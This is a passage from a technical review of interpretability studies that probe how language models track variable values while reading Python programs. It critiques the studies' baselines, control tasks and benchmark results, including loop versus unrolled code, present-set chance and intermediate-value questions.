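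As a control, they did the same to resolved programs. In value tracking, 96.0 per cent of the answers stayed correct, but in computing only 60.0 per cent did, so the method also did a lot of harm there. The control measures this harm, but it can't show whether a wrong answer changes because the model recovers its own earlier result or simply because the researchers added a vector they had selected for favouring the correct digit.

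For unresolved programs, the researchers took the vector from the first layer where the probe was correct and mixed it into a layer near the end, again at 30 per cent. Doing this four layers before the end corrected 34.0 per cent of value-tracking answers and 22 to 38 per cent across the families. In the controls, 84 to 100 per cent of correct answers stayed correct. An earlier version of the study attributed unresolved programs to the model running out of layers. Chen and colleagues are more cautious in the latest version, because most of the answers stayed wrong and the programs may need further computation that copying a vector into a late layer can't supply. These experiments used at most 50 failed and 25 resolved programs per family, so small differences between families mean little.

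The researchers also looked for the layer at which the models go wrong on overprocessed programs. They applied the model's final output step to the vector at every layer and noted where a wrong digit permanently overtook the correct one. They found such a layer in 82 programs, and in 65 of these it was among the last six. At that layer, they removed the part of the attention output that favoured the wrong digit over the correct one, which corrected 13.4 per cent of the answers. The same operation on the feed-forward block corrected 15.9 per cent, and removing a random direction corrected none. So no single layer or component is responsible for most of the errors. The late switch to a wrong digit seems to come mainly from attention in the general Qwen2.5 models and from the feed-forward blocks in the Llama and DeepSeek models.

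### When the program changes the value

In the function-call family, every nested function operates on the value. It may add a small number, pack the value into a dictionary and take it out again, or choose between two results. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B resolves 61.1 per cent of the programs with one function and 2.5 per cent of those with three, the steepest decline in the study.

The difficulty is more likely to come from the computation inside these functions than from the indirection of function calls, the cause given in an earlier version of the study. Many value-tracking programs also pass a digit through three nested functions, yet 63.4 per cent of that family is still resolved at depth three. The main difference is that the functions here compute something. Functions with a condition are the hardest, with 10.8 per cent resolved across all depths.

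Chen and colleagues argue that the main difficulty arises before the answer becomes ready, since the share of unresolved programs rises from 19.1 to 57.4 per cent as depth increases. Their figures also show a problem after readiness that is at least as serious. The answer becomes ready in 78 per cent of programs at depth one and 40 per cent at depth three. If the model had kept ready answers as reliably at depth three as at depth one, about 31 per cent of depth-three programs would still have resolved, but it lost the answer in more than nine out of ten of those that reached readiness. Many of these answers may never really have been ready, because the two measures only have to give the correct digit at one of 28 layers, which will sometimes happen by chance.

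At depth three, the model also answers correctly on only 4.0 per cent of the programs that never become ready. Its overall accuracy is therefore about 5 per cent, which is worse than guessing a digit at random, so it must be making systematic errors, such as returning an intermediate value or a digit from the text. Comparing its wrong answers with the intermediate values would be informative, because a model that often outputs the value after the second function has followed the program part of the way.

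Similarly, in the computing family, going from two arithmetic steps to four lowers the share of resolved programs from 42.6 to 12.6 per cent and raises the share of overprocessed programs from 25.4 to 47.5 per cent. The researchers infer that the model reaches the answer and then loses it. That inference assumes the early probes found a calculated answer, which is doubtful because the first correct layer hardly changes with the number of steps.

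Branches cause a different kind of error. When a condition tests a true-or-false variable, 18.5 per cent of programs are misresolved, compared with 6.5 per cent when it compares numbers. The patched runs in these programs settle on a wrong digit, so the model may have followed the wrong branch. The resolved share also falls from 76.1 to 45.5 per cent as nesting depth increases from one to three.

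### The same updates with and without a loop

The two loop families contain the same computations in different forms. The researchers were following up reports that writing out a loop line by line costs models more accuracy than other rewrites of the same code. The programs of most interest for variable tracking update two variables at once, for example:

```
def step(n, a, b):
    for i in range(n):
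        a, b = b, a + 1
    return a

total = step(4, 1, 5)
```

The unrolled version sets `a = 1` and `b = 5` inside the function and then repeats the line `a, b = b, a + 1` four times. In both versions, the pair (a, b) goes from (1, 5) to (5, 2), (2, 6), (6, 3) and (3, 7), and the answer is 3. Here the variables change value, and a model that simulates the program has to apply the updates in order.

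One might expect the unrolled form to be easier. A transformer could store the result of each update at its own line, while in a loop the body appears only once and has no separate position for each iteration. Yet for programs with two variables, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B leaves 53.6 per cent unresolved in the unrolled form and 23.5 per cent with a loop. Over all kinds of loop body, the result depends on the number of iterations:

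| Iterations | Resolved, loop | Resolved, unrolled |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36.2 | 46.1 |
| 3 | 45.1 | 27.9 |
| 4 | 24.9 | 11.8 |

With two iterations, the unrolled form is easier than the loop. Accuracy on the unrolled form then declines steadily as the number of iterations grows, which fits a model that follows the code line by line and makes more errors when there are more lines. The loop results don't show this pattern.

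The loop form may also allow a shortcut. In the example, if the number of iterations n is even, `a` ends up as its starting value plus n/2. If n is odd, `a` ends up as the starting value of `b` plus (n − 1)/2. Both starting values and n appear on the last line of code, so a model could compute the answer from them without simulating the loop. In the unrolled form, it would have to find the starting values further up and count identical lines. Chen and colleagues don't offer this explanation, and it works only if most of the programs use the same update rule.

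They interpret the difference as one of readiness. An earlier version of the study also claimed that loop syntax helps the model extract the answer earlier, because the first correct probe came at 10.2 per cent of depth for loops and 14.8 per cent for unrolled code, a gap of about one layer. The latest version describes these depths as comparable and locates the difference entirely in the later layers.

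To find its source, they compared 107 matched pairs of two-variable programs. The correct digit received similar scores in both forms up to layer 21. After that, it scored higher in the loop version, by 2.76 points at layer 26. Over layers 22 to 27, the feed-forward blocks (also called MLPs) added 1.34 points to this gap, while attention reduced it by 0.97.

For 70 pairs in which the model had answered the unrolled version wrongly, the researchers then copied outputs of these components from the loop run into the unrolled run of the same pair.

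| Transplant | Gap in the correct digit's score closed (%) | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward output, layers 25 and 26 | 82.6 | 13 of 70 |
| Feed-forward output, layer 26 | 59.8 | 1 of 70 |
| Attention output, layer 26 | 10.9 | 0 of 70 |
| Feed-forward output, layer 26, from an unrelated program | 29.5 | 0 of 70 |

The late feed-forward blocks clearly contribute to the loop version's higher scores, but closing most of the gap in scores corrected fewer than one answer in five. The loop version doesn't always give the right answer, and a higher score for the correct digit doesn't change the answer if another token still scores higher. At layer 26, the unrelated program achieved about half the effect of the matched one, so part of the gain does not depend on the particular computation. That control covered only layer 26, where the matched transplant corrected just one answer.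 The 13 corrections needed both layers, and there is no equivalent control for them.

Chen and colleagues limit this finding to one model and to programs with two variables. Even within those limits, it describes only how strongly the last layers favour a digit, and the model may have updated `a` and `b` in much earlier layers.

### Only the last token

The study probes for the final answer only at the last token of the prompt, and its vector transfers and mixtures act there too. Success at that position is consistent with the model keeping a running state, storing a record at each line, or looking up the value at the query. The early probe successes could come from copied digits, so they don't favour a running state. The long gap before readiness doesn't favour lookup, because a model that had stored a finished record at each line would also have to fetch the right one.

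Either mechanism could produce the effects of depth. If the model looks up the value at the query, longer chains take more layers to follow, which could explain why more programs stay unresolved. If it keeps a record line by line, a longer chain gives it more chances to store a wrong value. The study compares outcomes at the end of the prompt, where both problems look the same.

Probes at the earlier lines could show whether a model computes the variables' values as it reads or only when it reaches the question. Wu and colleagues probed after every assignment and Jin and Rinard after every operation, but on models that they had trained from scratch for those programs. The unrolled programs could be used to run the same test on a pretrained model. In the example, if the model computes the values as it reads, probes should find the pair (2, 6) at the end of the second update and (6, 3) at the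 end of the third, and patching the second line from a run with other starting values should change the final answer. If the model computes them only at the question, the probes should find neither pair, and the patch should have no effect.

This would still not distinguish a running state from a per-line record, because every update sets both variables, so a line's record is already the complete state. To distinguish them, the programs would also need lines that change only one variable.

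## Probes on real Python code and the baselines they must beat

Chen and colleagues generated their programs from templates, so they could give every program a one-digit answer and decide how many other digits it contained. In code that people write, a variable's value can be a number, a string, a list or nothing at all, and it may or may not already appear somewhere in the text. Here is a short function of the kind found in programming benchmarks, with a call to it:

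```
def small_total(prices, limit):
    total = 0
    count = 0
    for p in prices:
        if p < limit:
            total = total + p
            count = count + 1
    return total

small_total([5, 12, 8, 3], 10)
```

When the function returns, `total` is 16 and `count` is 3. A model has to add 5, 8 and 3 to get 16, which appears nowhere in the text, but 3 is also the last price. If a probe gives 3 as the value of `count`, it may be reading the result of counting or a copy of that price. A copy would be enough for the probe to get the right answer, since *Language Models Know the Value of Numbers* (2024) shows that linear probes can read the numbers in a text from a model's hidden states.

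### Two ways to calculate chance

Suppose a variable can have any of ten values, and three of them appear in the prompt. A random guess among all ten is right 10 per cent of the time, but if the answer is one of the three in the prompt, a random guess among those three is right 33 per cent of the time. This stricter baseline is called the present-set baseline, and it equals 1/K, where K is the number of possible values that appear in the prompt. A probe with 35 per cent accuracy is 3.5 times as accurate as a guess among all ten values, but only 1.05 times as accurate as the present-set baseline.

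Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, used this baseline in a task without code. Each prompt pairs eight nouns with eight action words, followed by 64 random tokens, and the model must then give the action paired with one of the nouns. The actions come from a pool of 25, so guessing from the whole pool is right 4 per cent of the time, and guessing among the eight in the prompt is right 12.5 per cent of the time. Across 14 models, linear probes on the last token found the right action in about 32 per cent of the prompts that the model had answered wrongly, well above both baselines.

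They also kept the list of pairs fixed and asked about each noun in turn. A probe that detects only which actions are present, or which came last, gives the same answer every time and is right for one noun in eight. The actual probes were more accurate than this by 37 percentage points on average. This check included questions that the model answered correctly, which are easier for a probe on the last token, so it is less informative about the errors. The check would be easy to apply to code by asking about `total` and then `count`.

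When a later instruction in the prompt replaced an earlier pairing, the probes' accuracy on errors fell to around the present-set baseline. This limit matters for programs because assigning a new value to a variable is the same kind of change.

In real code, a baseline of 1/K can be too strict because it assumes that the right value is in the prompt. If that holds for only 60 per cent of the variables and each prompt contains three values, guessing among them succeeds 20 per cent of the time, not 33 per cent. The baseline can also be too lenient, because a simple rule may do better than random guessing. For example, counters often start at 0, and the last value assigned to a variable is often the right one.

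### Control tasks

The older random-label control addresses a different weakness, the probe's ability to learn the task by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) applies this control to probes that predict a word's part of speech from a language model's vectors. The control task randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels, and the word keeps that label in every sentence. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

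| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large network can memorise nearly any labels, so its accuracy is weak evidence about the vectors.

For variables, the equivalent control would give each name a random value that stays the same in every program, such as 4 for `total` and 7 for `count`. Its result would depend on how easily the probe can read names from the vectors. It wouldn't show whether the probe's success on the real task came from a value the model had worked out or one it had copied. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone. The vectors usually encode which word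 they belong to, which is all the probe needs to look up the word's label.

A control can target a more specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a vector from a written chain of reasoning will produce the right answer when patched into another run. Vectors from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. One of the controls shuffles the labels only among vectors from the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis beat it. With code, researchers could shuffle the correct values among the variables of the same program. A probe trained on these shuffled labels could learn which values a program produces but not which variable has which value, so the difference in accuracy between it and a probe trained on the correct labels would measure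 binding.

### Final values in benchmark solutions

Ravulapalli and Chadha applied the present-set baseline to real code in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, where the probe had to predict a variable's final value. They ran reference solutions from MBPP and HumanEval, two collections of small Python programming problems, and recorded the variables with Python's `sys.settrace`. `sys.settrace` makes Python call a chosen function at each runtime event and pass it the current frame, which contains the local and global variables (*Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, 2026).

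The four code models that they tested gave the right value themselves in 70 to 75 per cent of cases. The probes' results look very different against the two baselines:

| Baseline | Chance | Probe accuracy relative to chance | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten possible values | 10 per cent | 2.8 to 3.7 times | 28 to 37 per cent |
| Values in the prompt | About 31 per cent | 0.9 to 1.2 times | 28 to 37 per cent |

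Both rows describe the same accuracy. Before the experiment, the researchers set a target of twice the looser baseline, and three of the four models reached it. But guessing among the visible values would score about 3.1 times that baseline, so it would also have reached the target. Against the present-set baseline, the confidence intervals of all four models include the result expected from guessing.

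The probes predicted the variable's actual final value about twice as often as the most recent value in the text (25 against 12 per cent), which is one sign that they detected more than the most recent value. But beating one poor rule, always choosing the most recent value, doesn't establish that the models had tracked the variables.

These results also don't show that the values are absent from the models. The researchers present these tests as measurements on the models' errors, where the right value is hard to detect. If a probe learns mainly to read the answer that the model is about to give, it will tend to repeat the model's mistakes and can do worse than guessing on these programs. A probe that only matches the present-set baseline there might still pick up some information about the right value.

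A second control also gave an unclear result. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli and colleagues read an action from the model's activations and wrote it into the prompt before the question. This raised accuracy by an average of 20.5 points across six models. Inserting a wrong action lowered accuracy in all 18 runs. For executed code, Ravulapalli and Chadha report that the probe's value still helped more than a wrong value on the model with the clearest result (0.49 against 0.33), but the wrong value also repaired errors on every model. An improvement after inserting the probe's value therefore does not show that the value itself was responsible. Any inserted value may remind the model which variable the question is about or what form the answer should take.

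The remaining tests suggest that the probes recover what the text states better than what must be worked out from it. In CRUXEval-O, models predict the outputs of short Python functions. At the position of the answer, probes recovered the function's input at 12.7 to 16.0 times the chance rate, but its output at only 2.7 to 5.1 times. The planned comparison on the models' errors had too little data, with 7 to 12 errors per model instead of the required 40. In a prose task about objects in boxes, probes found an object's original location in 54 to 87 per cent of cases, but its location after later changes in at most 29 per cent.

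The study is a preprint by two employees of Efficient Computation Inc. They don't state how many executed programs they used, and they name only one of the four code models, "deepseek". They say the corrected analysis package is not yet in their public repository. The main lesson doesn't depend on these details, because 3.7 × 0.10 and 1.2 × 0.31 both give an accuracy of about 0.37.

### Right values behind wrong answers

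One of Ravulapalli and Chadha's tests did produce a strong result. On six models that followed a variable through Python programs, probes recovered the right value at 5.8 to 9.3 times the present-set baseline when the models answered incorrectly. The value can still be in the text, although the researchers reason that it can't be because the task requires following it through the program. In `b = 8`, `q = b`, `z = q`, a reader has to follow the value from line to line to find `z`, but the 8 appears on the first line. If the value were absent, a guess among the visible values would never be right, and 1/K would be the wrong baseline.

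Even a probe that genuinely finds the right value behind a wrong answer doesn't show that the model lost information on the way to its output. Let Z be the right answer, R the vector just before the output step, S the scores computed from it, and Ẑ the answer with the highest score. Each is computed from the one before, so

H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ),

where H is the uncertainty about Z that remains. Comparing a probe on R with the model's answer only compares the two ends.

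In the two-score example from the first section, the model always answers "0". A probe on R can find the correct value of Z every time the model is wrong, but the score for "1" also identifies Z exactly. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the information failed to reach the output scores. The remaining uncertainty about Z is zero given R, zero given the scores S, and one bit given the answer Ẑ. All the information is lost in the final step, when the model keeps only the highest-scoring answer.

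To show that information is lost earlier, between the vector and the scores, researchers have to compare a probe on each. In their six programming models, Ravulapalli and Chadha found that the vector probe never did better than the scores. They also ran the comparison on Pythia-1.4B, using six noun–action pairs and new wording in the test prompts. On the fully trained model's 193 errors, the vector probe was right 14.0 per cent of the time and the score probe 18.1 per cent, with no reliable difference in how well they predicted the answer. Guessing among the six visible actions would be right 16.7 per cent of the time, so neither probe clearly found the answer, and the comparison can't show whether information was lost.

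### Probes before and after training on execution

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CODERL+*, used probes to examine what a model gains from learning to predict the effects of code. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on programming problems. In the ordinary version of this training, the model gets a reward when its program passes the tests. In their version, the model also receives programs that failed, each with an input, and predicts the final value of each variable. Its reward for this task is the share of values it gets right.

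They then probed the original model, the one trained only on passing tests, and the one with the extra task. Each model wrote solutions to HumanEval problems from prompts with one example input and its output. The researchers ran each solution on that input and recorded the final values of its numeric variables. They fed the code back into the model that wrote it and took the vector at each variable's last occurrence. For every layer, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the variable's final value from this vector.

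The model with the extra task had the lowest prediction error at every layer, most clearly in the middle layers. Jiang and colleagues conclude that its representations better capture how code executes, not just patterns in the text. The experiment can't support that conclusion, because it doesn't distinguish tracking a variable's value from guessing a typical one.

The researchers scaled the values separately for each problem to run from −1 to 1. Suppose three calls of `small_total` end with `total` at 16, 40 and 25, and `count` at 3, 4 and 2. If all variables of a problem share one scale, as the description suggests, 2 becomes −1 and 40 becomes 1. The values of `count` become about −0.95, −0.89 and −1. A probe that always predicts −0.95 for `count` is then off by at most about 0.06, without any information about the prices.

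The researchers split each problem's examples between training and testing, so the probe can identify a problem and variable from training and output the average it learned for them. Holding out whole problems would have prevented this. One very large value would also compress all the others towards −1, making them easy to predict.

It is also unclear whether the text fed back to the model includes the input. If the researchers fed back only the function, the text would be the same for every call, and no probe could distinguish the call that ends with 16 from the one that ends with 40. If they included the original prompt, the text would contain the expected output, which is also the final value of `total` in a correct program. The probe could then succeed by finding a copy of the output.

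Because each model read its own code, the three sets of probes also had to predict the values of different variables. One model might write the loop above, while another writes `return sum(p for p in prices if p < limit)`, which has no `total` or `count` to record. A lower average error may mean that a model's code had variables with more predictable values. Training that makes programs correct more often could also lower the error, since more variables would then end with the expected output. The comparison should have used the same programs for all three models.

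The researchers don't report what error a simple guess would produce. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) proposes a measure that includes one:

error reduction = 1 − (probe error / control error).

The control is a probe fitted to shuffled values. If the real probe's error is 0.10 and the control's is 0.40, the reduction in error relative to the control is 0.75. If both errors are 0.10, the reduction is zero. For the probes in *CODERL+*, the values would have to be shuffled separately for each variable in each problem. Otherwise, the control wouldn't learn each variable's average value in each problem, which the real probe can use.

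The extra task made the model much better at predicting what functions return, so its representations may well have changed as the researchers suggest. A comparison on the same programs could show whether they did.

In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) recorded two coding agents' models as they edited real projects over dozens of steps. Their probes predicted properties of the code rather than the values of variables: whether the current version parsed, passed its tests, failed fewer tests than at the start, or broke tests that had passed. For passing all tests, the probes reached an AUC of up to 0.83, meaning that the best probe ranked a passing version above a failing one 83 per cent of the time. With shuffled labels, the AUC fell to 0.50, the level of guessing. This rules out memorisation alone as the explanation, but the probes could still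 have relied on earlier test results or signs that the task was easy. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) tests one such surface cue, prompt length, and finds that a similar signal remains after controlling for it.

### What a convincing test would need

A good test would use values that a program computes, that don't appear in its text, and that vary enough to make guessing difficult. Ravulapalli and Chadha found that real code often fails the last condition, because many of the values that were absent from the prompt were empty lists, empty strings or true-or-false values. Researchers can choose inputs to avoid this. They can also find pairs of inputs that contain the same numbers in different places:

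| Call | `total` | `count` |
|---|---|---|
| `small_total([5, 12, 8, 3], 10)` | 16 | 3 |
| `small_total([5, 10, 8, 3], 12)` | 26 | 4 |

Neither 16 nor 26 appears in the text. A probe that detects only which numbers are present must make the same prediction for both calls, so it can get `total` right for at most one. Testing the probe on `count` as well would show whether it distinguishes the variables.

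A probe may predict a value that is absent from the text even if the model never computed it, because a linear regression can add. If the vector contained copies of the four prices, the regression could combine them into a rough estimate of `total`. Researchers should therefore fit the same kind of probe to the bare numbers in the text, the variable's name and the function's identity, and measure how much better the probe does with the model's vectors. Jin and Rinard's changed-meaning control would also help, for instance with labels from a version of the program in which `<` means "greater than".

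Researchers should test the probe on functions left out of its training data and give every model they compare the same code and inputs. A study of wrong answers also needs enough wrong answers and a probe on the model's output scores. These steps wouldn't show that the model uses the value. To test that, researchers could patch vectors from the second call into the first, at positions after the loop, and check whether the model's answer for `total` changes from 16 to 26. In projects that read files or call outside services, the probe's labels would have to be probabilities because, as Siems and colleagues point out, the text doesn't determine a single value.

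## Predicting program results, with and without written intermediate values

A simpler way to test whether a language model can follow programs is to give it a program and an input, ask for the result and count the right answers. This requires no access to activations, so it also works for commercial models that outsiders can't probe. But a right answer is compatible with all four accounts of variable tracking. A model asked for the result of `small_total([5, 12, 8, 3], 10)` may update `total` as it works through the loop. Or it may recognise from the name and layout that the function adds up the prices below a limit, and add 5, 8 and 3 without following any variable. A wrong answer is also hard to interpret, because the model may have tracked every value correctly and made a mistake in the last addition.

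Researchers learn more when they alter the program or the question so that a particular shortcut stops working. They have done this by rewriting programs, changing the rules of the language, and asking for values from the middle of a run. The newest models in these studies date from late 2025, so current models may well do better.

### Rewriting the program

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, gave nine models Python programs along with altered versions that compute the same thing. Each altered version has one of these changes: renaming variables, mirroring comparisons (`n % 2 == 0` becomes `0 == n % 2`), negating a condition and swapping its branches, turning `for` loops into `while` loops, or moving the last one or two iterations of a loop to the lines after it. A model that succeeds only because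 it remembers a program's text and result should fail on the altered version.

A later revision of the study adds GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. These are the percentages of right answers on LiveCodeBench, a set of 479 programs from programming contests:

| Version | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1 | 100.0 | 62.6 |
| Variables renamed | 98.5 | 68.1 | 76.6 |
| Comparisons mirrored | 81.0 | 76.0 | 58.5 |
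| Branches swapped | 78.3 | 71.4 | 50.7 |
| `for` turned into `while` | 72.4 | 55.3 | 49.1 |
| Last iterations moved after the loop | 29.0 | 29.6 | 18.4 |

The researchers conclude from drops of up to 70 points that the models have no stable grasp of what programs do, but the size of these drops is doubtful. In the last row, all nine models keep between 24 and 33 per cent of their original score, whether that score was 33 per cent or 100. Models of such different ability are unlikely to keep such similar shares by coincidence. The pattern would make sense if only about 30 per cent of the programs had a loop suited to this change and the rest were counted as wrong. The scores for swapped branches and converted loops may have the same problem, since many programs have no `else` or no `for`. Chen and colleagues, who wrote an unrolled version of every loop program, found a much smaller loss in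 the model they examined most closely.

Renaming is the most reliable of the five tests, because nearly every program has a variable to rename. Eight of the nine models got more programs right after renaming, possibly because a program could have two renamed versions, which gave them two chances. GPT-5.2 evidently doesn't need meaningful names. Gemini 3 lost almost a third of its right answers on programs that other models handled better than before, so its loss is probably real, although the five-minute limit on each exchange may have contributed. Smaller models can also be sensitive to names. Qwen2.5-Coder and SemCoder, a model trained to explain program execution, both solved a short function that builds a set called `arr` but failed when the set was called `eAJMfVcq`, even after five rounds of feedback.

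The models had to explain each answer in writing, and most could try again after a wrong answer. Experts read the explanations for the original contest programs and found flawed reasoning in 55.1 per cent of those for correct answers from Llama 3.2, a small general-purpose model. The figure was 10.3 per cent for Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.2 per cent for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. The benchmark came out in 2024, so it may have been in the training data of the two strongest models.

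A model can still use one important shortcut after a program is rewritten. Even if `total` has a different name, `small_total` adds up the prices below a limit, and a model that recognises this can predict the result without tracking the variables' values.

### Changing the rules of the language

*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* tests models on a small C-like language whose formal rules are in the prompt. In one version of the rules, operators trade meanings, so that `+` subtracts and `<` means "greater than". A model therefore can't rely on a program's familiar purpose. In another version, symbols from the Caucasian Albanian script, which models will rarely have seen, replace the usual operators. The model must give the final values of all variables, and one wrong value makes the whole answer wrong.

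Normally, `x = 5 + 3` followed by `y = x - 1` sets `x` to 8 and `y` to 7. If `+` and `-` swap meanings, the same code sets `x` to 2 and `y` to 3. A model fails if it recalls the usual result or tracks only the variable it expects the program to return.

These are the percentages of entirely correct answers on 162 programs adapted from human solutions, typically 19 lines long:

| Model | Usual rules | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
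|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 7 | 86 |

Success under swapped meanings is strong evidence that a model follows the program step by step, because no familiar calculation gives the right values. Failure is much weaker evidence that the model can't follow the program this way. QwQ got 86 per cent right with new symbols, so it can apply rules from the prompt and keep track of the values, but it seems to have trouble ignoring the usual meaning of `+`. When the researchers wrote the same swapped rules in a coarser notation, its score rose from 7 to 71 per cent.

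Another test used randomly generated programs with a median length of 794 lines. These programs have no purpose that a model could recognise and use to guess the results, so success is informative even under the usual rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro got all the final values right in 69 per cent of them under the usual rules and in 39 per cent with swapped meanings. On contest solutions that another model had translated into the language, it scored 94 per cent under the usual rules. The random programs execute a median of 86 assignments and the translated ones 62, so the number of assignments can't explain much of the gap. Length and deeply nested branches and loops are more likely causes.

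In a stricter task, models had to give the complete trace, meaning every intermediate state and every rule applied. Seven of the eleven models never managed this even on the short programs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 32 per cent of cases, compared with 99 per cent for final values. The lower score is compatible with high accuracy on each step. A typical trace has 20 steps, and a model that got each step right 94.5 per cent of the time would complete 0.945²⁰, or about 32 per cent, of such traces. A model could also fail by naming the wrong rule even if it got every value right.

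### Asking for values from the middle of a run

A model may work out a program's result from the input without following the steps, a shortcut that works even on unfamiliar code. Questions about intermediate values test for this. *CoRE* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, April 2026) collected 255 solutions by seven models to 60 programming problems. It then asked eight models for the solutions' outputs and for values that variables take during the run.

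One sample question concerns a function that goes through a list, multiplies each entry after the first by a factor, adds the entry before it and keeps the last digit. The question asks what the second entry becomes for the list `[1, 5, 9]` and the factor 2, and the answer is (5 × 2 + 1) mod 10 = 1. The function returns `[1, 1, 9]`, so the model could also get this value from the final result. The question is a better test if later steps overwrite the value.

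The table gives the percentages for six of the models. The first three columns of scores come from prompts for a direct answer, and the last column comes from prompts to reason in writing first.

| Model | Outputs right on average | Problems right in every version | Intermediate values, direct | Intermediate values, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.4 | 84.6 | 19.0 | 64.9 |
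| o3 | 95.7 | 83.5 | 9.7 | 67.6 |
| Claude 4.5 | 89.8 | 65.9 | 62.4 | 64.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.0 | 56.0 | 68.0 | 64.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 86.8 | 41.8 | 27.7 | 64.7 |
| Claude 3.7 | 67.2 | 12.1 | 61.9 | 63.0 |

GPT-5 gets 84.6 per cent of problems right in every version, but only 19.0 per cent of intermediate values. Gao, Peng and colleagues call this gap "superficial execution", meaning that the model gets the output right without reasoning correctly about the states that lead to it. This explanation is doubtful because Claude 3.7, by far the worst of the six models at predicting outputs, answers three times as many intermediate questions correctly as GPT-5. GPT-5 and o3 may have misread the short prompt or given answers in a form that the scoring rejected. Comparing their wrong answers with the program's other values would help to settle this.

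With written reasoning, seven of the eight models score between 63 and 68 per cent on intermediate values, although the share of problems they get right in every version ranges from 34 to 88 per cent. The similar scores on intermediate values suggest that the test itself limits how high models can score, for instance because some questions are ambiguous or have wrong reference answers. The percentages in the third column are also multiples of 1/91, which doesn't fit a benchmark of 60 problems.

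The comparison between versions is more convincing. Models tended to predict outputs best for solutions written by models of their own family, so familiar style seems to help. This supports the general point of Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's study and doesn't depend on how many programs they could rewrite.

A correct answer about an intermediate value doesn't show that the model computes that value whenever it predicts the program's output. The question specifies a variable and a point in the program's execution, and the model may compute the value only when asked, as in lookup at the query.

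Older results suggest that ordinary software is harder for models than contest problems. Roy, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeSense*, ran tests from 744 real projects in Python, C and Java and recorded the values at each statement. Claude 3.5, the best of the 14 models tested, correctly predicted the effect of three consecutive Python statements in only about 20 per cent of cases. Models predicted the number of loop iterations better than the values after the loop, perhaps because the number can appear in the code itself, as in `range(100)`.

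### What a written trace changes

The strongest models in these tests usually write out some reasoning before they answer, and this changes what they have to keep in their activations. Consider a program of four lines:

```
a = 3
b = a + 4
a = b * 2
c = a - 5
```

To give the value of `c` immediately, a model has to add 4 to 3, double the 7 and subtract 5 from the 14. Each calculation needs the result of the one before, and all of them have to fit within the model's layers. Now suppose that the model writes the program's state after each line:

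```
a = 3        # a=3
b = a + 4    # a=3, b=7
a = b * 2    # a=14, b=7
c = a - 5    # a=14, b=7, c=9
```

When the model writes the 14, it only has to find `b=7` in the comment above and double it. For the 9, it takes 14 from the next comment and subtracts 5. Each step is now a short lookup and one calculation, and the model can use all its layers again for each token, so the limits on depth apply to each step instead of the whole program. Reassignment also becomes easier, because the latest comment contains only the current value of `a`.

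This trace is a running state that the model keeps in the text. If the model noted only the variable it had just set, such as `# a=14`, the text would contain a per-line record, and the model would have to look further back for `b`. In either case, a right answer shows that the model can carry out the steps, but not that its activations would have held the values without the text. Written traces also have drawbacks, since a loop with a thousand iterations needs a very long one, and the model will copy a wrong value into every later step that depends on it.

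Written reasoning greatly helps models that don't use it by default. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, four older models of this kind got all the final values right in 31 to 50 per cent of the short programs when they answered directly and the prompt contained no rules. When the prompt asked for written reasoning, they got 68 to 81 per cent right. Writing lets a model record intermediate values, but the model still has to get each step right. It didn't help these models when operators were swapped, and their scores stayed below 10 per cent.

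### From scratchpads to training on traces

Nye and colleagues introduced the *scratchpad* in *Show Your Work* (2021). They trained language models to write intermediate results before the answer. For Python programs, these results were the values of the variables, line by line.

Meta applied the idea on a much larger scale in its Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model released in September 2025. *CWM* (2025) says the aim was to teach the model more about code than it can learn from program text alone. After general pretraining, Meta trained it on records of actions and their effects, taken from a Python interpreter and from software environments in which an agent runs commands. The Decoder's *Meta's Code "World Model" aims to close the gap* reports over 120 million Python runs, with the states of the variables recorded line by line. The model can simulate a program's execution step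 by step.

Meta's model scored 94 per cent on HaltEval, a test of predicting whether a program will finish, and 65.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real projects. Neither score measures how accurately the model tracks variables. A model can often tell that a loop will end without knowing the values the loop produces. Meta also trained the model by reinforcement learning on coding, mathematics and software engineering, so the scores don't isolate the effect of training on execution traces.

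Training on traces requires the full state after every step, as in Li and colleagues' permutation experiments. It may therefore also teach a model to hold values in its activations when it writes nothing down. Researchers would need probes or patches to test this.

### When values appear during written arithmetic

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, examined the activations of models while they wrote out solutions. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the usual name for written reasoning.) The researchers posted the first version in December 2024. Their problems are short lists of equations with a question, such as `A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?`. After three worked examples, the model copies the equations and solves them one at a time:

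`A=1+B, B=2+3, B=5, A=1+B, A=1+5, A=6`

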